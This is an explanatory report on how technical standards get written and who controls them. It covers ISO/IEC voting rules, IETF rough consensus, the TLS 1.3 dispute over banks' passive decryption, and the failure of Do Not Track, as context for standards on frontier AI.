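# How technical standards for frontier AI get written, and when industry takes part

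## What a technical standard is and how it gets written

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out how to build, test or manage a product or process. There are standards for the dimensions of shipping containers, the drop test for bicycle helmets, and the format of the messages that browsers and web servers exchange. Most standards are voluntary unless a law, contract or customer requires them. The standards bodies that develop and publish them are mostly private organisations, and employees of the affected companies do much of the writing.

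Work on AI standards began before 2020, according to *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents business. It is still an open question who should write standards for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The answer depends partly on the standards bodies' rules, which determine who may propose a text, who edits it and how many objectors it takes to stop it.

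The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that contains rules, guidelines or descriptions of characteristics that many users can apply repeatedly to an activity or its results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses this definition in a slide presentation, *The International AI Standards Landscape*, to distinguish standards from the voluntary guidelines that it and other agencies publish on their own authority. Under this definition, a company's internal safety policy is not a standard either, even if many competitors copy it.

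### Kinds of standard

A compatibility standard lets different makers' products work together. Each firm that adopts it makes it more useful to the others, so companies often have a commercial reason to agree on one, though they may fight hard over whose design to use. A safety standard sets requirements meant to prevent harm, usually at a cost to the firm. Much of the benefit goes to users and bystanders, and a firm that complies alone bears a cost that its rivals avoid. A firm may still want the standard if its rivals would have to comply too, or if buyers ask for proof of safety.

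In an essay on standards for advanced AI, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung suggest that perhaps most standards serve interoperability or reduce information costs. If so, firms' long record of cooperating on standards is mostly about compatibility and is weaker evidence about safety. Some standards serve both compatibility and safety. An encryption protocol, for example, protects its users but works only when the software at both ends follows the same specification.

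Standards also differ in what a company has to show. ISO/IEC 42001, which ICC calls the cornerstone of international AI standards, covers management. An organisation that adopts it must demonstrate that it can evaluate and reduce risks, document its data well and communicate clearly with partners and customers. Independent auditors can check that it does, but the standard sets no limit on how often a model may fail. A performance requirement limits a measured result. For example, under EN 1078, the European standard for bicycle helmets, a laboratory drops a helmet onto an anvil, and the acceleration of the dummy head inside may not exceed 250 times that of gravity.

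Performance requirements need tests that people trust, and these are more available for some aspects of AI than for others. NIST, working with outside stakeholders, rated testing methods and metrics as urgent and ready for standardisation, but said that test datasets need more scientific work and that interpretability (how far people can understand a model's workings) needs significant foundational work. Standards writers can set process requirements without waiting for this work. O'Keefe and colleagues see another advantage in process requirements, because a developer with a duty to make extensive efforts to find safety problems cannot treat a completed checklist as proof that its system is safe. Their weakness is that an auditor can confirm that a company held its risk reviews without learning whether the product is dangerous.

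### Who may vote

Countries are the voters in ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The new edition of their rulebook, the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), gives each country one vote in joint committees. Much of the international work on AI standards takes place in SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the joint committee on information technology, JTC 1. Companies have no vote there, but their engineers take part when a national standards body appoints them as experts to a working group, where they formally act in a personal capacity. Companies also sit on the national committees that decide how a country will vote, and a multinational can have staff on several of them.

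The European bodies CEN and CENELEC also vote by national delegation, but they give larger countries more weight in formal votes. Their members must adopt an approved European standard and withdraw national standards that conflict with it.

Companies, universities and other bodies pay to join the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes standards for the web. Each member, whatever its size, has an equal say in the formal review of a draft. Member firms also make the decisions in other industry consortia, but the founders write the bylaws and can reserve seats on the steering board for the largest contributors.

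The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) represents the United States in ISO. It doesn't write standards itself but accredits organisations that do, provided their procedures are open, allow appeals and balance the interests on the voting committee. For a safety standard, balance customarily means that no interest group, such as manufacturers or users, holds more than a third of the seats. Manufacturers therefore cannot pass a safety standard by themselves, but they come close to being able to block one, since approval commonly takes two-thirds of the votes.

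The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's core protocols, has no members. Anyone may join its mailing lists, participants speak as individuals, and nobody votes on a standard.

### One document from proposal to publication

EPUB/A, an archival version of the EPUB format for electronic books, has been through most of the ISO/IEC procedure. Two committees began it as a joint project in 2024. By July 2026, national bodies had approved the draft and a final text was in preparation, according to the ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) newsletter. ISO and IEC have also merged their separate rules into one edition, effective 5 October 2026. *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026), a letter from ISO's director for standardisation policy with a guide to the changes, announces a single, stricter timeline for all projects.

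Under the new edition, a project starts with a new work item proposal. A national body, another committee, or a non-profit association with the right kind of liaison status can submit one, but a company cannot. The proposer nominates a project leader and must supply at least an outline, though it should make every effort to supply a first working draft. The committee's P-members, the countries that have signed up to participate actively, then have 12 weeks to vote, or eight if the chair shortens the period. To be accepted, the proposal needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting, and at least four of those in favour must promise to provide experts, or five in a committee with 17 or more P-members.

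A working group then produces a working draft, and the experts must reach consensus on it before anyone votes. EPUB/A's drafters consulted librarians, publishers, e-book retailers and suppliers of digital rights management, the software locks on commercial e-books. They excluded executable code, as well as links to outside fonts and media, because such links eventually stop working. They also considered requiring richer metadata for preservation but dropped the idea because extra requirements could deter publishers from adopting the format, a trade-off that drafters of voluntary standards face throughout their work.

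Next, the secretariat circulates a committee draft for comment. The comment period is eight weeks by default and 16 at most. The committee must respond to every comment, and the secretariat circulates revised drafts until the chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus. The chair may skip this stage if the experts already agree.

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", reached by trying to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leadership decides whether an objector counts as an important part of the concerned interests. If the objector does not, the objection goes into the minutes and work continues. If the objector does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve the dispute, but it need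 not succeed, and the rules expressly deny the objector a veto. If the chair is still in doubt, a two-thirds vote of P-members can decide whether the text moves on.

The enquiry draft goes to every national body, including those that took no part in the committee, for a 12-week vote. It passes if at least two-thirds of the P-member votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted. When nearly all the voters are P-members, the limit on votes against is the harder condition to meet. For example, if 30 P-members vote and no one else does, a draft with 22 votes in favour and eight against fails, even though more than two-thirds supported it.

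A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee prepares a final draft, and national bodies vote on it for six weeks under the same thresholds. ISO or IEC publishes the standard within six weeks of approval.

The four rounds of voting and comment take a total of 38 weeks at their default lengths. Drafting and answering comments take most of the remaining time. A project has 36 months to reach the final vote, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. If it misses the deadline, ISO or IEC cancels it automatically. EPUB/A took about two years to reach its final text.

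### Who holds the pen, and who can hold things up

The table sets out how the ISO/IEC rules distribute control over wording and opportunities for delay.

| Step | Who chooses the words | What an opponent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The proposer, through the outline or first draft | Vote no with a justification; decline to nominate experts |
| Working draft | The project leader or editor, with the experts | Withhold agreement in the working group |
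| Committee draft | The editor, revising in response to comments | Submit comments that need answers; join one other country to force a meeting before the text moves on; maintain a sustained opposition |
| Enquiry draft | The editor and working group, after the vote | Assemble more than a quarter of the votes; join one other country to force a meeting on the chair's next step |
| Final draft | Nobody, apart from correcting errors | Assemble more than a quarter of the votes |

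The post of project editor is new and optional, and if a committee does not appoint one, the project leader does the editing. The editor has little formal power, because the rules require the editor to follow the group's instructions. But when the group asks for a clearer clause or for two proposals to be merged, the editor still chooses the wording. Whoever writes the base draft, the text a committee adopts as its starting point, has similar influence. Anyone who dislikes a passage has to propose a change and win support for it, and uncontested passages stay as first written.

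The new deadlines have made delay a more effective way to block a standard. ISO or IEC will cancel a project that has not reached the enquiry stage six months before its limit, so opponents who can keep a text in committee for 30 months may stop it without ever winning a vote. To avoid cancellation, the committee can ask for the extension or publish the text as a Technical Specification, a lesser document that needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting and is exempt from the one-quarter rule. National bodies have eight weeks to appeal against a decision, but an appeal is of limited use to opponents because work continues, up to and including the final vote, while it is pending.

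A standard can also begin as a document that an outside body has already published. Under an adoption procedure that, as Rossi explains, replaces the older fast-track routes, a committee may send such a document directly to the enquiry vote. A committee member or liaison association can propose this, and the proposal needs a two-thirds majority in a four-week ballot. The outside body may stipulate that its document must not enter the ordinary drafting process. In that case, the adoption ends if national bodies' comments show that the text needs immediate technical changes. For a consortium with a published specification, this route preserves far more of the original wording than an ordinary project would.

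### Rough consensus and running code

The IETF's approach goes back to a 1992 talk in which David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, told IETF engineers that they rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". The chairs of a working group judge whether rough consensus exists. At a meeting they may ask people to hum for or against a proposal, which lets them gauge opinion without counting votes. They then confirm the result on the mailing list, where people who did not attend can object. Rough consensus depends on whether the group has properly considered and answered objections. One engineer can therefore stop a design by showing that it fails, but an objection that the group has already answered does not block a proposal, even if a hundred people repeat it. The whole IETF can comment one last time before a steering group approves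 the document.

"Running code" means that working software counts as evidence in debates over a standard. Developers often implement a protocol while its text is still changing, and their tests expose ambiguities that readers miss. A document can enter the standards track without an implementation, but to reach the highest grade, Internet Standard, it needs at least two independent implementations that work together.

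A company therefore needs different things to block a text in the two systems. In ISO and IEC, a little over a quarter of the votes is enough if each comes with technical comments, and the objectors don't have to persuade anyone else. In the IETF, the company needs an argument that the chairs cannot regard as answered. If it fails, it can still decline to deploy the standard. The IETF's emphasis on code also suits compatibility standards better than safety standards, because a correct exchange of messages between two programs shows that a protocol works, but not whether a product is safe.

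### How a voluntary standard acquires force

Legislators can make a standard binding by referring to it in law. In the usual American sequence, according to O'Keefe and colleagues, industry experts converge on good practices, a private standards body turns some of them into a standard, and a later law or regulation incorporates that standard by reference. A 1995 statute, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act, and a White House policy document, Circular A-119, favour such private standards over government-written ones, though federal agencies may still write their own. In the EU, the law often comes first and sets general requirements, and standards then supply the detail. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. World Trade Organization rules give international standards a special status, which makes them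 harder for governments to ignore when writing technical regulations.

Buyers can also make a standard effectively mandatory without legislation. If a government department or large company requires certification as a condition of purchase, suppliers that want the contract must comply. ICC urges governments to cite market-driven standards in both regulation and procurement. Its members would benefit, since companies help write those standards and would face fewer conflicting national rules.

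Insurers and courts put looser pressure on companies to follow standards. An insurer can refuse cover, or charge more, when a customer ignores a recognised standard. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories because they wanted electrical equipment tested. In a US negligence case, failing to follow an industry standard can count as evidence of carelessness. Compliance helps the defendant but does not guarantee a win, because a court may find the whole industry's practice too lax. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has implied that following independent standards may help show compliance with laws it enforces.

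These routes give companies a reason to care about a standard long before it binds anyone. They also carry a risk of what O'Keefe and colleagues call industry capture, because many of the drafters work for regulated firms. O'Keefe and colleagues also note that US law gives genuine standard-setting special protection from antitrust claims, so a standards body is one of the legally safer places for competing AI developers to work together on safety.

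NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, does measurement research and contributes experts and text to standards work, including preliminary "zero drafts" for standards bodies. But it is one stakeholder among many and has no power to impose rules on AI companies. Under the division of labour NIST described in early 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates American and foreign AI systems, develops best practices for AI security, and makes voluntary agreements with frontier developers to test models before release.

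## TLS 1.3: an internet security standard adopted over banks' objections

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, along with much other internet traffic. It is meant to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and message forgery (Rescorla, 2018). *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, published as RFC 8446, defines the version that the IETF developed between 2014 and 2018. Its editor, Eric Rescorla, worked for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

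The TLS standard serves both compatibility and safety. Browser makers and large web companies wanted version 1.3 and helped develop it. Much of the burden fell on banks and other companies that monitored encrypted traffic inside their own networks, and most of them heard about the change late.

The previous version, TLS 1.2, dated from 2008. Researchers then found increasingly practical attacks on the protocol, while companies pressed for faster connections. Thyla van der Merwe gives these as the two reasons for the rewrite in her thesis, *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol*. She writes that the IETF had usually repaired TLS after attacks, but for version 1.3 it sought security analysis before deployment. Mozilla reported that the new version needed one round trip between browser and server to set up a connection, while TLS 1.2 needed two.

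### Drafts, trials and proofs

The working group developed the text through a series of public drafts, and the final 160 pages came from draft 28, according to the IETF's publication notice (2018). Companies began using TLS 1.3 before it was final. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, began supporting it in 2016, according to SecurityWeek. By August 2018, Firefox and Google's Chrome had shipped draft versions, and Google and Facebook were running TLS 1.3 on their servers.

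These trials showed that some firewalls and other network equipment mishandled the new protocol and broke the connection, which nobody could have discovered by reading the draft. In *Intent to Implement and Ship*, a notice about Chrome's rollout, Google's engineers warned that users behind certain Cisco firewalls would not be able to connect to servers that supported TLS 1.3. They had told Cisco the previous December and expected a fix the following week. They could use Chrome's field trial system to adjust the rollout if other failures appeared.

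The working group changed the protocol in response. *Minutes IETF100* (Salz, 2017) records that David Benjamin presented measurements from Chrome at the group's Singapore meeting in November 2017, and that the group discussed changes that would bring TLS 1.3's failure rate down to that of earlier versions. The room hummed strongly in favour, but the chairs wanted Mozilla to confirm Google's numbers, at least approximately, before the text moved forward. According to Feisty Duck's *TLS 1.3 is here*, the faulty equipment made the project take longer than expected.

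The trials could not show whether an attacker could read the traffic. Academic cryptographers worked on that question while the drafts were still changing. Cremers, Horvat and colleagues wrote a formal model of draft 10 for Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that none exists within the model. They found an attack on delayed authentication, which lets a server ask a client to prove its identity after the connection is open. The working group still had many drafts in which to respond, and the researchers later modelled draft 21. The final standard cites 14 papers on its security, according to a Mozilla post quoted by TechTarget.

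A proof of this kind holds only for the model and its assumptions, so it cannot rule out mistakes in a company's software. It still gave the draft's supporters a kind of evidence few safety standards have at publication. It also made late amendments harder, since anyone who wanted to change how the two sides agreed on keys could expect to be asked for the same analysis.

### The change that ended passive monitoring

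Before a browser and server can encrypt anything, they have to agree on a secret key. Earlier versions of TLS let them do this with static RSA key exchange, in which the browser generated a secret, encrypted it with the server's public key and sent it to the server. Only the matching private key could decrypt it. But a server kept the same private key for a long time, so anyone who obtained a copy and had recorded the traffic could decrypt past sessions as well as new ones.

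TLS 1.3 relies mainly on ephemeral Diffie-Hellman key exchange instead. In its simplest form, both sides know a large prime number *p* and a base *g*. The browser picks a random number *a* and sends g^a mod p, the remainder when g^a is divided by p. The server picks a random *b* and sends g^b mod p. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both arrive at g^(ab) mod p. An eavesdropper sees both messages but has no practical way to calculate this shared number. Both sides then discard their secrets, which provides forward secrecy, meaning that a thief who later steals the server's long-term key cannot decrypt old recordings.

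Many companies had depended on its absence to monitor their own networks. They installed a copy of a server's RSA key on a monitoring device, which received a copy of the internal traffic and decrypted it. The device could check for intruders as the data passed, or store the encrypted data so that engineers could investigate a fault days later. Because the monitoring was passive, it did not slow or interrupt the connection.

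By May 2014, the working group had agreed to remove static RSA, according to *TLS 1.3 Draft Prepares to Drop Static RSA Key Exchange*, a post by msm1267 on the technology news site Slashdot. The group still planned to support a static form of Diffie-Hellman, in which the server reuses its secret, but the final standard removed that too.

### The banks' objection

On 22 September 2016, Andrew Kennedy wrote to the working group on behalf of BITS, the technology policy division of the Financial Services Roundtable. The organisation represented about 100 of the 150 largest US financial services companies. Kennedy said that he had only recently learned of the plan to drop RSA key exchange, and that almost all of these institutions ran TLS internally and had invested heavily in passive decryption.

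Some of the uses he listed, such as detecting malware and diagnosing network faults, were common to many large companies, but others were particular to finance. Banks monitored transactions for fraud, and the law required them to keep the communications of certain employees, including broker-dealers, in a form that investigators could retrieve and read. When another participant questioned this last use, Kennedy explained in *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3* (2016) that a bank could fire an employee who evaded the controls but would still be liable for the missing record.

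Kennedy also explained why he thought the alternatives were inadequate. Monitoring software on each computer would be harder to maintain than a few network devices, and an employee being monitored could tamper with it. Servers could export the temporary key for every session, but on a busy server no one could tell in advance which session would matter. Proxies that decrypted and re-encrypted the traffic would add delay and a new point of failure wherever a bank wanted to inspect it. Banks could stay on TLS 1.2 for a time, but he expected security flaws, browser makers or regulators to force them off it eventually. He asked the group to delay its last call, the closing round of comments, until the standard included a workable solution.

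The cryptographer Kenny Paterson (2016), speaking only for himself, answered "no", explaining that the group was trying to build a more secure internet. He added that BITS was "a bit late to the party". He was right about the timing, since the text had reached draft 15 and RSA key exchange had been removed about a dozen drafts earlier.

The banks objected late but still got a hearing. The group discussed the subject at two meetings, and almost two years passed between Kennedy's letter and publication. But the banks had lost the advantage of defending the existing text. In 2014, opponents of removing RSA could have tried to show that there was no consensus for the change. By 2016 the draft already excluded RSA, so the banks had to build a consensus for putting something back, which their opponents only had to block.

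### Two attempts to restore monitoring

The first attempt came within six weeks, when Matthew Green (2016), in *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3*, proposed letting a server reuse its Diffie-Hellman secret, the *b* in the example above, and give copies to monitoring devices. By July 2017, Green had four co-authors and the proposal was aimed at the standards track. The new version, under the same title (Green, Droms and colleagues, 2017), presented it as an option for internal networks. Equipment at the edge of the network would still use fresh keys with customers' browsers, and only the connections behind it would use the static key.

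The design appealed to companies because it required no changes to client software. Green and colleagues argued that exporting temporary keys would leave a large enterprise with billions of them to manage. They also acknowledged that their proposal was a "deliberate weakening" of some security properties, since anyone who stole the static key could decrypt every recorded session that used it.

Opponents pointed out that no technical measure could confine the method to a data centre. A website could use it on the open internet and hand the key to a government or another third party without the visitor knowing. The Internet Society's *Rough Guide to IETF 99* called the draft controversial and reported that many participants did not think the IETF should discuss it. They cited RFC 2804, the IETF's policy of not considering wiretapping requirements when it writes standards. In slides for the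 2017 Prague meeting, supporters replied that the method was not wiretapping, because either end of an encrypted connection can always share its secrets.

In Prague on 19 July 2017, the chairs asked for a hum on whether to work on visibility in data centres. The room was evenly split, according to Housley (2017), who co-wrote the Green proposal. The agenda also included a project by NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence to implement the proposal, so there was interest in the idea outside the banks. The hum did not show consensus, and the draft expired in January 2018 without being adopted.

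Russ Housley thought many of the critics in Prague would look differently at a design that required both client and server to agree. *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (Housley and Droms, 2018) proposed one. The client would signal at the start of a connection that it was willing to let others read the session. If the server agreed, it would encrypt the session's secrets so that authorised monitoring devices could recover them, and include the encrypted secrets in its reply. Either side could refuse, and anyone watching the exchange could see that the option was in use.

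This answered the complaint about secrecy but not the rest of the criticism. At the London meeting on 19 March 2018, the IETF's minutes show participants objecting that:

- nobody had analysed the extension as thoroughly as TLS 1.3 itself;
- a client would know that it was sharing the key, but not with whom;
- a state could force operators to hand over keys;
- an intruder who reached the monitoring system could read all the traffic that passed through it.

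Kathleen Moriarty suggested restricting the design to connections between servers inside a data centre. The proponents declined, because in some companies the client was another kind of device, such as a payment terminal in a shop. This made the containment problem harder to dismiss. The chairs asked participants to hum for or against adopting the proposal and found no consensus. Two days later, the group learned that the TLS 1.3 draft had been approved, and the minute-taker wrote that "the crowd rejoices".

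In a mailing-list exchange on the day of the London session, *the IETF participant choice* (2018), Tony Rutkowski said that the proponents had explained the need very well but that the IETF was never going to take on the solution. Another participant replied that asking to weaken TLS was premature because no one had yet properly analyzed the whole system, including the claim that other methods would cost too much.

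### ETSI publishes a variant

ETSI, a European standards body with more than 850 member organisations, published its own version of TLS 1.3 in October 2018, two months after RFC 8446. *Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2018) called this version "enterprise TLS", or eTLS. eTLS used a static Diffie-Hellman key that a company might replace daily or weekly. In its announcement (2018), ETSI said eTLS had been created "by industry, for industry".

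Forum shopping means taking a proposal to another standards body after one has refused it, or because its backers expect a friendlier reception there. The ETSI variant fits this description well. Gillmor, who wrote a draft advising TLS clients to refuse connections that use the variant, called the variant's mechanism very similar to the Green proposal and said it addressed none of the earlier concerns. The ETSI specification also cited a paper by Steven Fenter, one of Green's co-authors, on why enterprises need passive decryption.

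Some evidence points the other way. ETSI had begun its wider work on network devices and encrypted traffic before the London hum, and the IETF had complained about part of it in July 2017. ETSI also responded to the objection about secrecy by requiring the server's certificate to disclose that others might hold the key. But an annex allowed exceptions, and an ordinary TLS 1.3 client could connect without checking the disclosure. The client could refuse the monitoring only by ending the connection.

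The IETF could not stop another body from publishing a standard, so it focused on the name. In a statement of 5 December 2018, security area directors Benjamin Kaduk and Eric Rescorla reminded ETSI that in August 2017 it had said it did not plan to use "TLS" except for the IETF's standards. They argued that the static key violated TLS 1.3's design assumptions and made eTLS a different protocol, which should have a different name. ETSI (2019) agreed to call it Enterprise Transport Security and published a renamed edition in March 2019. In its reply, ETSI did not offer to change the static key and defended the needs its members had raised. The banks therefore got a published standard for their method, but without the TLS name or the support of browser makers.

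### Whether argument decided the outcome

TLS 1.3 spread quickly. According to Mozilla, about 5% of Firefox connections used it when it was published in August 2018. A year later, the share was 27% in Firefox and 30% in Chrome, according to the IETF. The IETF also reported that TLS 1.3 was used more in the first five months after publication than the previous version had been in five years. These figures are old, and because they cover browser connections, they do not show how many banks adopted TLS 1.3 on their internal networks. The standard is still in use. In July 2026, the IETF replaced RFC 8446 with an updated text, RFC 9846, again written by Rescorla (2026).

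The companies that deployed TLS 1.3 had their own reasons to want it, including faster page loading, so its adoption was not simply a victory for the better argument. Google controlled both a leading browser and some of the world's busiest servers, and could use the protocol between them without anyone else's agreement. The Chrome notice listed OpenSSL, Akamai, Cloudflare and Facebook as supporters. The banks had no comparable way to delay deployment.

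The two failed proposals help to distinguish the effect of argument from the effect of market power. Browser makers could not have stopped the Green proposal just by declining to implement it, because it worked with unmodified clients. *Strengthening Internet Security and Accommodating Data Center Requirements* (2017), a personal essay on the IETF's blog, pointed out that the proposal didn't need the IETF's approval either. The proponents wanted the IETF's endorsement, and they failed to get it because about half the room in Prague did not support the work. The objection that nobody could confine the method to a data centre was a good one, and the proponents never found an answer that didn't require changes to client software.

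The Housley–Droms proposal let clients choose whether to use it, so browser makers could block its use on ordinary web connections. Richard Barnes (2017) had predicted that browsers would be unlikely to offer such an option. In London, a participant asked what the point was if browsers did not want to implement it. Deployers' preferences therefore counted as an argument at the meeting, but they did not settle everything, since many internal clients are not browsers. Support also did not divide neatly by employer, as Ralph Droms worked for Google when he co-wrote the proposal.

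The group changed the nearly finished protocol when faulty firewalls interfered with deployment, but in that case it had failure rates from Chrome and a fix that did not require giving a third party the keys. The banks described serious costs, but they were asking for a weaker security property, and the failures they predicted would occur inside private networks, where browser makers could not measure them and would not be affected by them. The arguments therefore explain much of why the group kept the text as it was. The protocol's rapid adoption owed more to the companies that had already built it. Banks could keep TLS 1.2 on their internal networks for a while, but this delayed only their own upgrade.

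## Do Not Track: a web privacy standard that advertisers did not accept

The banks that disliked TLS 1.3 could not stop browsers and websites from using it with each other. Opponents of Do Not Track (DNT) were in a much stronger position. A browser could send the signal on its own, but the signal had no effect unless the advertising companies that received it changed their practices. Most never did, and W3C, the web standards consortium, closed the project in 2019, more than seven years after work began.

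### A request without instructions

When a browser asks a server for a page or an image, it sends a few lines of text, called headers, with the request. DNT added another header, in which "DNT: 1" meant the user preferred not to be tracked and "DNT: 0" meant the user would allow it. If the user had made no choice, the browser sent no DNT header. The header went to the site being visited and to third parties, such as the advertising networks and audience measurement firms whose content appeared on the page. Third parties were the main concern because they could recognise the same browser on many sites and build a profile from its visits.

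Mozilla said that sending the header took only 13 lines of code. But the header did not specify what a recipient should do. An advertising network might stop showing adverts based on past browsing but still record each visit, or stop recording visits but keep some logs to detect fraud.

W3C accordingly split the work into two documents. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (final version 2019) defined the header but not the recipient's duties. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019) was meant to define those duties, and most of the conflict was about it.

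### Regulators press and advertisers make a pledge

In 2007, ten consumer groups asked for a national Do Not Track list modelled on the US Do Not Call list for telephone marketing. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2009 that companies should give people a choice about data collection for behavioural advertising, and browser makers began adding a Do Not Track signal in late 2010. W3C's working group first met in September 2011, a few months after the European commissioner Neelie Kroes had called for a prompt industry standard. This history comes from the group co-chairs' *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (W3C, 2013).

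At first the advertising industry offered to cooperate. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of US trade associations, ran a programme that let people opt out of targeted adverts. At a White House event in February 2012, it pledged to add browser signals to that programme and expected them to work within nine months. The programme did not stop companies from collecting data, but a month later the FTC, which had also endorsed the signal, said that an effective system should opt people out of most collection too.

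The pledge would have cost the industry little if people had used the browser signal as rarely as they used the DAA's own opt-out. Justin Brookman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out that fewer than two million people had opted out by April 2013, in a country of more than 300 million. The DAA's supporters replied that many visitors to its website had read about targeted advertising and decided to keep it.

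### Whether a default expresses a choice

In June 2012, the working group reached consensus that browsers should not send DNT by default. Around the same time, Microsoft decided to turn it on by default in Internet Explorer 10. Yahoo and other sites said they would ignore that browser's signal, according to Computerworld's *W3C rejects ad industry attempt hijack do not track specs*.

Advertisers argued that a default setting expressed the software company's choice, not the user's. Websites could not tell which it was, because the header was the same either way. The objection had merit. The final specification, whose editors worked for Adobe and Apple, also required a deliberate choice by the user, on the grounds that recipients would otherwise have no reason to treat the signal as a preference. But many people never change a default, and a user who sends no signal has not consented to tracking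 either. The specification partly accepted this argument, since recipients that received no signal still had to follow whatever law applied to tracking without consent.

The default also affected how much money was at stake. In July 2013, Mike Zaneis of the Interactive Advertising Bureau said his members were receiving the signal from 20–25% of users and expected the share to approach 50%. He said the industry had once been willing to treat the signal as an opt-out, but that this was "no longer tenable". Shane Wiley of Yahoo added that antivirus programs, browser add-ons and network routers could also insert the signal. Alex Fowler of Mozilla asked for published evidence of how common this was, and the chairs concluded that the extent of the problem was unclear.

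In May 2013, the working group had discussed a framework, presented by the DAA's general counsel, that tried to address the problem directly. It would have kept the choice in the browser's settings panel and used technical and other measures to stop anyone but the user from turning the signal on. Many participants doubted these measures could work. The DAA's next proposal left the existing draft's safeguards on user choice unchanged and instead reduced what a company had to do when it received the signal. That change would also have applied to people who had deliberately turned DNT on.

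### Two meanings of tracking

Peter Swire, a law professor who had become co-chair in November 2012, circulated a new draft of the compliance document on 10 June 2013. The DAA and its allies proposed a different text, and the group had to choose one as its base draft.

The June draft defined tracking as keeping or using data after a network interaction had ended, if the data could be associated with a particular user, browser or device. A third party that received DNT: 1 could do this only for listed purposes, such as security. The DAA's definition covered only the web addresses that someone visited across unaffiliated sites, so a company that deleted the addresses could keep what it had inferred from them. Wiley gave the example of a cookie numbered 1234 with an interest score of 4 for off-road vehicles and 14 for buying flowers. The company could keep using those scores to choose adverts,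 whatever the DNT setting.

Aleecia McDonald, Swire's predecessor as co-chair, objected that companies could claim to comply while continuing to track people and show them targeted adverts. The Online Publishers Association, a trade group, also thought the DAA's text would fall short of what consumers expected.

Supporters of the DAA's text said many more companies would adopt it. They argued that the June draft was too broad and would reduce the variety of publishers on the web without a matching gain in privacy. Some also argued that rules that fell mainly on third parties would hurt competition by favouring large companies whose sites people visited directly.

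On 15 July, the chairs chose the June draft. They concluded that under the DAA's text the signal would change neither targeting nor collection, so the text failed the group's criterion that a standard should significantly change existing practice. Adoption was another criterion, and the chairs noted that Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla preferred the June draft. But browser makers could only send the signal, and the companies that had to act on it largely opposed that draft.

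Fielding, the Adobe engineer who co-edited the header document, also complained that the chairs had weighed the objections to the DAA's text but not those to the June draft, including Adobe's objection that the draft defined tracking too broadly. The wording the chairs chose was later changed. The header document that W3C published in 2019 limited tracking to data about a user's activity across multiple distinct contexts. This was closer to the DAA's position on that point, though it did not include the exemption for interest scores.

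### The advertisers leave

The DAA withdrew on 17 September 2013. In its letter, Mastria (2013) said that after two years the group had still not defined tracking, the harm it wanted to prevent or the effect of a user's choice. He argued that W3C was suited to technical questions but had strayed into public policy, and he accused Swire of abandoning its procedures. The DAA said it would set up its own process to study browser signals. This was a form of forum shopping, because the DAA was moving the issue to a forum it would run itself.

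Swire (2013) replied the same day that the group had spent more time on the DAA's text than on any other proposed change, and that the chairs had used a procedure that predated his appointment. He had also come to think that no standard could win active support from both the DAA and those who wanted stricter privacy rules. By then he had left the post of co-chair. Advertisers were not the only ones to lose confidence. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher and one of the signal's original designers, had resigned over the lack of a path to consensus.

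Still, when the talks failed, advertising companies could continue collecting data and showing targeted adverts, and the DAA kept its own opt-out programme, while privacy advocates gained no new protection. The DAA's stated reasons may have been sincere, but its members benefited from having no standard. Formal models of bargaining help explain why firms in that position do not concede.

The working group carried on without the DAA. In August 2015, the header document became a Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which W3C invites companies to implement a specification. By 2018, all the major browsers could send the signal, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). But websites faced no penalty for ignoring it. Olejnik, a privacy researcher, recalls that Twitter honoured the signal at first and later stopped. In January 2019, W3C closed the group and published both documents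 as Notes, which are not endorsed by W3C's members. The reasons given in the header document were insufficient deployment and no sign of planned support.

### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC) revived the idea in 2020. According to Wikipedia's *Global Privacy Control*, GPC's developers included Sebastian Zimmeck, a professor at Wesleyan University, and Ashkan Soltani, a former FTC chief technologist, working with privacy-focused companies. Like DNT, GPC is a one-line header, "Sec-GPC: 1". Users send it to ask a site not to sell their personal information or share it for advertising elsewhere.

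The drafters did not have to negotiate what a recipient of the signal must do, because California law already specified it. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents tell a business to stop selling their data, and regulations under the act require businesses to accept a browser signal as such a request. The group behind GPC said it had worked with the state attorney general's office to make the signal legally binding, according to Sourcepoint's *What Is Global Privacy Control*. In October 2021, Soltani was named the first executive director of the state's new privacy agency, now called CalPrivacy.

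GPC entered W3C's formal process only later. The first public working draft, W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2024), listed three former editors and four current ones, including Brookman, who had edited the DNT compliance document until 2013. GPC was still a working draft in June 2026, so businesses had a legal duty to honour the signal well before W3C had finished standardising it.

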